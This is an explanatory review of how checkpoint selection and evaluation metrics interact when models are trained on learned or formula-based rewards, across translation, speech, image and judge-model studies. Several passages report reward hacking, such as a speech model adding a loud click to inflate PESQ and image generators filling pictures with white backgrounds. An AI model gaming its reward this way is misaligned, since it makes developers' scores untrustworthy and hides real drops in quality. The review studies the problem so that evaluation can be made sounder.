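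The tie-breaking rule is questionable too. If a checkpoint gets 80% of 600 questions right, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so many checkpoints will be practically tied. PragReST describes the later step as the more conservative choice because it has had more training, but the earlier step is safer if the judge has errors that the model can learn to exploit.

The selected checkpoints did well on benchmarks that did not involve the judge. Over three runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 78.7% to 83.0% after training on worked answers, and to 83.6% after GRPO. The selection rule applied only to the GRPO stage, so at most 0.7 points of the gain depended on it. The developers did not compare the rule with any other, so a better checkpoint may have existed.

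PragReST limits how much a model can exploit its judge because the judge compares short answers with a reference, training includes a KL penalty, and the runs are short. Selecting checkpoints by the training reward would be riskier for a model that writes essays judged without a reference.

### RECURSE: four rules compared with hindsight

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) directly compare checkpoint selection rules in *RECURSE*, one of the few papers to do so. They trained language models to be better judges. Given an answer and a list of criteria, the model explains its reasoning and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A copy of the same model, updated at every step, then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4, and this score is the reward.

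Human labels played no part in the reward, but Liu and colleagues did use them to choose checkpoints. Their validation set had 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. A language model proposed the correct decisions and people checked them. The researchers compared four rules on two runs of 200 steps, with a checkpoint every ten steps:

- Rule accuracy is the share of the model's yes-or-no decisions that match the labels.
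- Correlation with gold measures how closely the copy's scores follow the scores that the labels imply.
- The fixed endpoint is simply the last checkpoint.
- The combined score adds the copy's accuracy to the model's own.

The formula for the combined score is

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

where $A$ is rule accuracy and $e$ is the average error in the copy's scores, divided by 4 to put it between 0 and 1.

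They then tested the chosen checkpoints on four other benchmarks. The shortfall is how far a chosen checkpoint scored below the run's best checkpoint on each benchmark, averaged over all four. The best checkpoint may differ between benchmarks, so a shortfall of zero may be impossible.

| Selection rule | Qwen3.5-9B: step chosen | Shortfall | Gemma-4-E4B: step chosen | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
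| Combined score | 130 | 1.20 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Rule accuracy | 180 | 5.41 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with gold | 200 | 5.51 | 110 | 1.23 |
| Fixed endpoint | 200 | 5.51 | 200 | 0.95 |

The combined score did much better than the other rules on Qwen and tied with rule accuracy on Gemma. But the Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark, whose score is a correlation instead of a percentage. Between steps 130 and 200, that correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.345. This counts as a loss of 9.6 points in the average, more than half of the 17.1 points lost across all four benchmarks. The other three lost an average of 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing changes in this correlation with percentage points.

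Rule accuracy failed on Qwen even though people had checked the labels. From step 130 to step 200, accuracy on the difficult criteria rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, but the copy's average error grew from 1.03 to 1.32 points, which lowered the combined score from about 0.74 to 0.70. Accuracy on the full list of criteria for the same 100 prompts fell from 95.3% to 89.7%.

The problem was therefore the narrow set of criteria, since the model had improved on the difficult criteria while getting worse on the rest. Accuracy on the full list also peaked at step 130, so a broader validation set might have worked as well as the combined score. Using the full list would also have avoided most of the human checking, because language models had labelled it.

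The argument for giving the copy's error double weight is weaker than the result. GRPO-style training depends on differences between scores, and the error in a difference is at most the sum of the two scores' errors but can be much smaller. If the copy overrated everything by one point, $e$ would be 0.25 even though every difference was correct. Such a shift would rightly not affect the correlation. In practice, any weight from about 1.6 to 11 selected the same region of each run, so the exact value mattered little.

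Liu and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, which they left out of this comparison. Its last checkpoint was 1.3 points better than the selected one on one benchmark, 1.3 points worse on another, and about equal on the other two. The choice of checkpoint may have mattered less for this model because its run lasted only 75 steps and used a KL penalty, which the two smaller models' runs did not.

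The comparison doesn't include PragReST's rule of selecting checkpoints by training reward. Late in training, the copy had begun to give mediocre reasoning scores of 3 or 4, so that rule would probably have favoured a late checkpoint.

### Images and learned preference scores

There is little evidence for images, and it shows more about how different scores change during training than about how well they choose checkpoints. Developers often train image generators on a preference score, a neural metric trained on people's choices between pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies one such score, HPS, and tracks other measures of how attractive an image is and how well it matches the prompt. A model could learn to make attractive pictures that ignore the prompt, and a second measure of attractiveness might not reveal this.

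*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator trained to raise PickScore, another preference score:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the reward) | 22.34 | 23.31 |
| HPS | 0.279 | 0.315 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.92 |
| CLIPScore | 27.99 | 27.81 |

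CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, was the only score that didn't improve, but it fell too little to show real damage. Without a KL penalty, PickScore rose slightly further, to 23.41, but ImageReward reached only 1.24. Under another training method in the same paper, reward hacking filled the images with plain white backgrounds.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure for image generators, is harder to classify as neural or rule-based. Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, converts every image into a list of numbers called features. A fixed formula then compares the features of real images ($r$) with those of generated images ($g$):

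$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the features, $\Sigma$ is their covariance, and a lower distance is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 because the generated images vary too little.

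FID is a formula applied to features learned by the Inception network, so it can't detect differences between images that those features don't capture. It isn't trained on human preferences, so it doesn't share PickScore's rating errors. But it doesn't use the prompt, so it can't replace a measure such as CLIPScore when developers choose a checkpoint.

### Speech and predicted listener ratings

In speech research, listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score. Neural metrics such as UTMOS, NISQA and DNSMOS predict this score from the audio alone. Developers use them as rewards. For example, *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a speech generator to raise UTMOS. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) points out that developers also use these metrics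 to choose checkpoints.

Alavi and Williamson trained a small model that removes background noise from speech. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the reward was SSL-MOS, a predictor they had trained on listener ratings. The table shows the average change over three runs:

| Measure | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-MOS (the reward) | Neural, no reference | +0.263 |
| NISQA | Neural, no reference | +0.335 |
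| UTMOS | Neural, no reference | +0.018 |
| DNSMOS | Neural, no reference | −0.075 |
| PESQ (quality) | Formula, clean reference | −0.226 |
| ESTOI (intelligibility) | Formula, clean reference | −0.057 |
| SI-SDR (distortion) | Formula, clean reference | −6.1 dB |

All three formulas got worse, while two of the three other neural metrics improved. Selecting by NISQA would have favoured the trained model even more strongly than the reward did. A fall of 6.1 decibels means the power of the speech relative to the distortion dropped to about a quarter of its earlier value. It is uncertain how bad this sounds, because there was no listening test and the change in PESQ varied widely between runs.

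Word error rate barely changed. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The formula is fixed but the recogniser is a neural network, so word error rate is only partly rule-based. It also measures only whether the words are recognisable, and speech can become unpleasant to hear long before a recogniser starts to transcribe it wrongly.

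Some developers now include word error rate in the reward. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) combines it with DNSMOS and a measure of how closely the voice matches the intended speaker. This should discourage garbled speech, but word error rate is then no longer an independent check, especially if the same recogniser is used for both the reward and the check. The same applies to BLEU in the combined translation reward.

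### PESQ: a formula that models learned to exploit

PESQ compares processed speech with a clean recording using a fixed model of human hearing. It contains no neural network, but a model can still learn to exploit it. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained a noise-removal model to raise PESQ and chose the checkpoint with the best PESQ on validation speech. They also trained the same network to minimise the squared difference from the clean recording. Lower is better for word error rate, and higher is better for the other measures:

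| Audio | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The model scored higher on PESQ than any published system. But ten audio experts rated its output below the original noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. The problem showed up in the scores from SI-SDR, DNSMOS and POLQA, the official successor to PESQ, but word error rate hardly changed.

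Another version of the model, which the researchers also rewarded for adding distortion, raised its PESQ score even more simply, by putting a loud click at the start of each recording. PESQ adjusts the volume before comparing two recordings, and the click throws off this adjustment so much that PESQ underestimates the noise. The click itself doesn't count in the comparison because the next step multiplies the first sample by zero. When de Oliveira and colleagues added only such a click to noisy recordings, PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46.

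A small change to the volume calculation could block the click, but the model trained only on PESQ had exploited a different weakness. DNSMOS, a neural metric, revealed that this model had exploited PESQ, a formula. A selection metric's independence from the training objective matters more than whether it is a formula or a network.

Most developers combine PESQ with other training objectives, which should limit the damage. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026), de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They trained three versions of a noise-removal model, with no PESQ term, a moderate one or a strong one. Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of recordings and chose the better of each pair. From these choices, the researchers estimated preference strengths of 0.534, 0.371 and 0.095 for the three versions, which imply that listeners would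 prefer the version without PESQ to the version with a moderate PESQ term about 59% of the time, and to the version with a strong term about 85% of the time.

The choice among these three models resembles a choice among checkpoints, so it shows which metrics would have selected the listeners' favourite. The results were the same on both test sets:

| Version with the best score | Metrics that would select it |
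|---|---|
| No PESQ term (listeners' favourite) | SI-SDR, ESTOI, DistillMOS, word accuracy |
| Moderate PESQ term | POLQA, SCOREQ, CBAK |
| Strong PESQ term (listeners' last choice) | PESQ, CSIG, COVL |

DistillMOS and SCOREQ are both neural metrics, and they disagree, so neither neural nor rule-based metrics are reliably right. Some margins are too small to be meaningful, particularly for word accuracy. CSIG, CBAK and COVL are each a weighted sum that includes PESQ, so they are not separate checks. In this study, PESQ accounted for 59% of the variation in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. A developer who trained on PESQ and selected by COVL would be using almost the same metric for both.

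### References, rules and human judgement

In noise removal, unlike in translation, every validation example automatically comes with an exact reference, because researchers make the noisy recordings by adding noise to clean ones. Image prompts and open-ended questions to a language model have no single correct output, so neither task has an obvious counterpart to BLEU. For images, FID can only compare whole collections.

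Fields also differ in how much a rule can check. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, so a neural metric adds nothing. For speech, a program can check the words but not the sound. For images, it can check whether the right number of objects appears, but only after a neural network has found them. When a rule covers only part of the task, a good score on that part can hide a decline elsewhere, as it did on RECURSE's difficult criteria.

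People can spot white backgrounds in a page of images at a glance, and de Oliveira and colleagues heard the PESQ model's high-pitched sounds in a quick listening check. Subtler differences take longer to judge. The twelve experts in the later PESQ study made 672 comparisons, including practice and attention checks, which is more than two hours of listening at six seconds a clip. Translation needs raters who know both languages, and judging medical answers takes physicians, so comparing even a shortlist of three checkpoints can be expensive in those fields.

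## How does the choice of checkpoint change what is reported?

A paper that compares training methods usually gives each method one row of scores, taken from a single checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint determines which model represents the method, and it can also inflate the score and change which method ranks first.

### Two methods with four checkpoints each

Suppose a team compares method A, which trains a model to optimize a neural metric, with method B, which trains it on human translations. The scores below are invented, and the validation and test sets are large enough that chance doesn't affect them.

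| Checkpoint | Human rating | Neural metric | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 72 | 75 | 52 |
| A2 | 76 | 80 | 54 |
| A3 | 73 | 85 | 50 |
| A4 | 68 | 88 | 46 |
| B1 | 70 | 73 | 50 |
| B2 | 73 | 76 | 53 |
| B3 | 75 | 78 | 52 |
| B4 | 74 | 79 | 51 |

The team keeps one checkpoint per method. The next table shows what it would report under three selection rules, with A's score first.

| Selected by | Checkpoints kept | Human rating | Neural metric | chrF |
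|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural metric | A4 and B4 | 68 v 74 | 88 v 79 | 46 v 51 |
| chrF | A2 and B2 | 76 v 73 | 80 v 76 | 54 v 53 |
| Human rating | A2 and B3 | 76 v 75 | 80 v 78 | 54 v 52 |

Raters put method B ahead of method A by 6 points when checkpoints are chosen with the neural metric, but put A ahead by 3 points when they are chosen with chrF. The two methods' best checkpoints are only 1 point apart.

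All three effects are present here. Selecting by the neural metric changes which checkpoint is kept for each method. The ranking flips because A's selected checkpoint is 8 points below its best in quality, while B's is only 1 point below. The neural metric also inflates A's score. Between A2 and A4, the score rises by 8 points while the human rating falls by 8, so the metric's error grows by 16. A separate test set would not reveal this inflation, for the reason given earlier.

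The reporting metric can hide the reversal in ranking. A beats B on the neural metric under every selection rule, and its lead is largest in the one comparison where raters would prefer B.

### BLEURT in the training data and the selection rule

Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) used BLEURT for two of these jobs, selecting the MBR models' training sentences and selecting every model's checkpoint. Their main measure of quality was COMET-20, but they also reported scores from a 2023 version of MetricX, in case COMET-20 favoured the MBR models because of the human ratings it shares with BLEURT.

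An English–German model with 375 million parameters was fine-tuned in three rounds. The first used about 30,000 sentences from old WMT test sets, and the second used 200,000 sentences from the web. In both, the model learned from its own best outputs. In the third round it learned from translations by PaLM-2, a much larger Google language model.

The professional translators rated five systems, none of them fine-tuned on MBR outputs. The table gives each system's MQM score, where lower is better, and its rank under the automatic metrics. COMET-20, COMET-22 and chrF all ranked the systems in the same order as the translators did.

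| System | MQM | Rank by MQM, COMET and chrF | Rank by BLEURT | Rank by MetricX (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PaLM-2's QE outputs | 1.085 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on its own QE outputs | 1.099 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations | 1.183 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Original model with QE reranking | 1.289 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Original model with beam search | 1.422 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

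The disagreement comes entirely from the reranked system, whose outputs a version of MetricX had picked sentence by sentence. Without that system, all six metrics agree with the translators. The ratings therefore support using COMET-20 to measure the QE models, and they support the conclusion that QE fine-tuning improved on human translations alone. They are weaker evidence about the choice of teacher, because the top two systems differ by 0.014, or about one minor error in 70 passages.

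The ratings can't settle anything about MBR fine-tuning, and there the metrics often disagree. This table shows which side each metric scored higher.

| Comparison | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL | MetricX-23 | chrF | COMET-22 | COMET-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR fine-tuning (first round) v original model | MBR | Original | Original | MBR | Original | MBR |
| MBR v QE fine-tuning (first round) | MBR | QE | QE | MBR | QE | QE |
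| MBR v QE fine-tuning (PaLM-2 outputs) | MBR | MBR | MBR | MBR | MBR | MBR |
| Best MBR model v winner of WMT 2022 | MBR | MBR | Winner | Winner | Winner | MBR |

In the first round, the MBR model scored higher than the original on three metrics and lower on three, although the COMET-22 difference was only 0.01. The 0.23-point gain on COMET-20 was not statistically significant. The claim that the best MBR model beat the winning WMT submission holds on COMET-20 but fails on half of the metrics. With PaLM-2 as the teacher, the advantage of MBR over QE is much better supported because it doesn't depend on the metric.

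Finkelstein and colleagues chose every checkpoint by BLEURT and published no results under another selector, so the paper has no evidence that the selection rule caused the disagreements. Selecting by BLEURT may have kept an MBR checkpoint that was overfitted to BLEURT, in which case a different selector would have made MBR fine-tuning look better. It may equally have kept the best checkpoint available.

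The rule was also less independent for the MBR models, since BLEURT had already chosen their training sentences. A decoding experiment in the same paper shows what such a second dose of BLEURT can do. These are COMET-20 scores for the first round:

| Decoding method | Original model | MBR fine-tuned | QE fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 57.79 | 58.02 | 59.63 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 59.35 | 55.21 | 60.32 |
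| QE reranking with MetricX | 59.21 | 60.03 | 60.13 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT improved the original model's score and the QE model's, but lowered the score of the model already fine-tuned on BLEURT's choices by 2.8 points. With PaLM-2 as the teacher, the drop was 1.3 points. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect overfitting to the metric. Using a metric to choose one checkpoint optimizes for it much less strongly than using it to choose every sentence, so any effect on their checkpoints was probably smaller.

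### A gain of exactly zero

Checkpoint selection can also hide the effect of fine-tuning, as it did in the English–Japanese results. One baseline was fine-tuned on the original model's own beam-search outputs, and its COMET-20 score was 47.04, a change of 0.00. Finkelstein and colleagues explain that the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score was the one from before fine-tuning, so the "fine-tuned" row is the original model. The later checkpoints scored no higher on BLEURT, but the table doesn't show how much worse they were.

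The same baseline lost 0.71 COMET-20 points in English–German, and its BLEURT score on the test set fell from 76.78 to 76.14. Either the original model was not a candidate this time, or the chosen checkpoint's advantage on the validation sentences did not carry over to the test set. A reader comparing the two languages would think this kind of fine-tuning harmed German but not Japanese, when the difference may come from the selection procedure.

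The validation set also matters. It contained only news, while the test set also had conversations, online shopping and social media posts. In the first round, the QE model scored 1.61 COMET-20 points higher than the MBR model overall. The lead was 0.20 on news and conversations, but 2.56 on shopping and 3.05 on social media. A team that selected checkpoints and reported results using only news would have found almost no difference between the two methods.

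In *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) widened the validation data by adding the mixed 2022 test set and a version of the 2021 set divided into paragraphs, and they reported results on the 2023 and 2024 sets. They still used BLEURT to choose both the MBR training sentences and the checkpoints, and the COMET metrics remained the main measure of quality. For longer training passages they had to use MetricX, because BLEURT can process only 512 tokens of output and reference combined. That limit would also apply to selecting checkpoints with BLEURT on long documents.

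### TranslateGemma and 55 language pairs

Google's Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, describes a more recent system trained on several metrics at once. TranslateGemma is a family of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, built from the general-purpose Gemma 3 models. After ordinary fine-tuning came reinforcement learning with five rewards:

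- a QE version of MetricX-24
- AutoMQM, a language model trained on MQM ratings to mark errors
- chrF
- a language model that marks unnatural wording
- a general reward model for other tasks, such as reasoning

MetricX influenced training before the reward was applied. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each selected source text and kept the best according to MetricX-24. These translations became both training examples and the references for the chrF reward. A rule-based metric can therefore pass on a neural metric's errors when the neural metric was used to choose the references.

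The automatic scores improved consistently. On WMT24++, a benchmark of 55 language pairs, all out of English, the largest model's average MetricX-24 score improved from 4.04 to 3.09, with gains in every pair. Its COMET-22 score rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The team points out that COMET-22 was not among the rewards, which makes it a useful check, though not an independent one for the reasons given earlier.

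Professional translators then rated translations in ten language pairs from WMT 2025. The table shows their MQM scores beside the MetricX scores where both exist. Lower scores are better for both metrics. "G3" is the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and "TG" is TranslateGemma.

| Direction | MetricX: G3 27B | TG 27B | TG 12B | MQM: G3 27B | TG 27B | TG 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
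| English–German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.11 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.43 | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.36 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| English–Chinese | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.07 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | – | – | – | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
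| Czech–German | – | – | – | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese–English | – | – | – | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

For the largest model, the human ratings mostly confirm the gain. Ratings improved in seven translation directions, stayed about the same in the two into German, and got worse from Japanese into English. MetricX improved by similar amounts for Italian (28%) and German (27%), but the MQM score improved by 28% for Italian and not at all for German.

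The team traced the Japanese decline to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. This resembles the weakness Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET, but nobody has tested whether TranslateGemma's rewards failed to penalize these errors. The automatic evaluation could not have shown the decline, because WMT24++ has no Japanese–English pair.

The smaller model fares worse with the translators. On WMT24++, the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma beats an original Gemma 3 model more than twice its size, on average and in all seven directions in the table with MetricX scores. But the translators rated it better in two of the ten directions, equal in one and worse in seven. In Serbian, it has the best MetricX score of the three models and by far the worst MQM score. Using the wrong alphabet may explain part of that gap. When WMT's organisers asked for Serbian in Cyrillic,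 the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote 22% of its words in Latin letters, compared with 2% for the larger original model.

The two sets of scores come from different texts, and the 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, so some of these disagreements may be due more to the test sets than to the metrics. Even so, the claim that the smaller model outperforms a larger one rests on automatic scores, one of which comes from a metric that had influenced the smaller model's training data and reward.

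The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* gives the length of the ordinary fine-tuning (200,000 steps) but no rule for choosing a checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run. Readers therefore can't tell whether another checkpoint from the same run would have kept the gains in Marathi without the losses in Japanese.

### When automatic scores decide who gets rated

At WMT 2025, automatic scores affected which systems humans evaluated. Too many teams took part for raters to judge every system, so the organisers first ranked them with five metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used this ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For the others, the automatic rank became the official result. A developer who kept a checkpoint with inflated neural scores could therefore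 take a place in the human evaluation from another team.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in almost every automatic ranking. Its training reward used the largest version of xCOMET as well as GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate a translation. The rankings used five metrics: a smaller xCOMET, the related COMET-Kiwi, GEMBA run on two other language models, and MetricX. All except MetricX were closely related to the metrics in the reward.

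*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters ranked the model lower in most languages. In English–Japanese it fell to between 8th and 12th. The paper says the training reward may explain the difference. The model was still a strong system, and in ten language pairs it was the best among those that met WMT's limits on size and openness.

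The English–Czech scores show which metrics were misled. Raters gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.7 points and Shy-hunyuan-MT 87.1.

| Metric | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.633 | 0.658 |
| xCOMET | 0.574 | 0.639 |
| MetricX-24 (higher is better here) | −6.2 | −5.5 |

The scores from both GEMBA judges agreed with the raters, although GEMBA was part of the reward. MetricX, which was not part of it, still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. So a list of the metrics in the reward helps readers but doesn't show exactly which reported scores to distrust.

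Egyptian Arabic is the extreme case. Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first in the automatic ranking, but raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and a metric probably won't penalize this mistake if its input doesn't specify which variety the user wanted.

### When chrF++ both selects and reports

Selecting by a rule-based metric avoids inflating the neural scores, but it creates the opposite bias if the same metric supplies the headline result. Let $S(0)$ be the chrF++ score of the model before metric training and $S(1), \dots, S(K)$ the scores of its checkpoints. If the original model is one of the candidates, the gain on the validation set is

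$$\max_{0 \le k \le K} S(k) - S(0) \ge 0$$

The method can't appear to do harm on the sentences used to choose the checkpoint, whatever happened during training. On a separate test set the gain can be negative, but if any checkpoint improved chrF++, selecting by chrF++ will tend to pick it. The finding that training on a neural metric also raised chrF++ is therefore weaker when the checkpoint was selected by chrF++.

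In the invented example, A trails B by 5 chrF points when the neural metric selects the checkpoints and leads by 1 when chrF does. The chrF result gives the correct ranking here because A4 really is a bad model. It would be misleading for a method that improves translations by rewording them. Selecting with chrF++ would discard that method's best checkpoint in favor of the one closest to the reference's wording, and scoring with chrF++ would give no credit for whatever improvement remained.

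The same bias may affect the chrF++ gains of Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, who did not name their selection metric.

WMT itself used chrF++ alone to rank systems in Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that the neural metrics work in these languages. In Bhojpuri, the top three systems by chrF++ were also the raters' top three. Further down, the scores meant very little:

| System | chrF++ | Human score |
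|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 94.9 |
| ONLINE-B | 37.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6 | 82.8 |
| IRB-MT | 28.9 | 59.6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 28.8 | 1.7 |
| SalamandraTA | 28.2 | 35.7 |

Two unrelated systems differed by 0.1 points in chrF++ but by 58 points in the human evaluation. Comparisons using chrF++ are less reliable between unrelated systems than between checkpoints from one run. Still, if a paper's only evidence was a chrF++ score of 28.8, readers could not tell whether the system was usable.

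### What a paper should disclose

WMT's rules for 2026 promise human evaluation of every submitted system, except obviously broken ones and perhaps some of the weakest entries outside the main size and openness limits, and drop the preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026). *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), the announcement to participants, states that the organizers will no longer use automatic metrics to select systems for human evaluation. Inflated scores therefore no longer help a system reach that stage. A team's own checkpoint choice still affects the results, though, because raters see only the model that the team submits.

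Participants also had to fill in a questionnaire about their model and write a paper explaining how they built it, including the tools and training data. A separate task on video subtitles required a file covering models, training methods, data and "optimization techniques", according to WMT (2026). Participants following these instructions would naturally report the training metric, but they weren't specifically required to report which metric they used to choose the checkpoint, or which sentences they computed it on.

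The three translation studies that this section has compared leave different gaps:

| Information | Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) | *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | Garcia-Estrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training metric | BLEURT or MetricX, through the training data | MetricX, AutoMQM, chrF and two other rewards | COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE |
| Selection metric | BLEURT | Not stated | Not stated |
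| Main reporting metrics | COMET-20 and MQM | MetricX, COMET-22 and MQM | chrF++ |
| Selection data | WMT news test set from 2021 | Not stated | 100 sentences of unstated origin |
| Checkpoints scored | Not stated | Not stated | One every 50 steps |
| Result at the last checkpoint | Not stated | Not stated | For some collapsed runs |
| Result under a second selector | None | None | None |

A useful account names the metrics used for training, selection and reporting, and explains how they are related. Otherwise, a reader may not know that BLEURT and COMET-20 share human ratings, or that MetricX was used to choose the references for a chrF reward. The most important details about the selection data are its domain, the number of sentences, and whether any of those sentences were used in training or appear in the test set.

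A paper should report how many checkpoints were scored for every method it compares, so that readers can use the calculation given earlier to judge how much of the winning score could be luck. If 200 checkpoints were scored for a new method and only one for the baseline, part of the new method's lead comes from having more checkpoints to choose from.

Comparing the results at the best and last checkpoints shows how much a method depends on stopping at the right time. In the invented example, A's human rating drops from 76 at its best checkpoint to 68 at its last, while B's drops only from 75 to 74. Someone who needs a method for a language without good validation data may therefore prefer B, even though A has the higher peak.

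Selecting checkpoints with a second metric tests whether the conclusion depends on the first. This requires no further training or validation translations, because the team already has outputs from every checkpoint. It usually only has to score those outputs with the second metric and run the newly chosen model on the test set. If both metrics select the same checkpoint, the team can report that in one sentence. If the choice of metric changes which method comes first, as in the example, the team should not declare a winner without human ratings. As with the other settings, the team should decide before training which metric will select the checkpoint for the main result.

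Releasing the model's weights does not replace any of this, because it doesn't let outsiders test the checkpoints the team rejected. Google has published TranslateGemma, and WMT requires open weights from teams in its restricted track, so anyone can test the chosen model with a new metric. Publishing the validation translations from every checkpoint would let readers apply their own selection metric to all of them. For 200 checkpoints and 100 sentences, the translations would come to 20,000 lines of text, which is small enough to attach to a paper.
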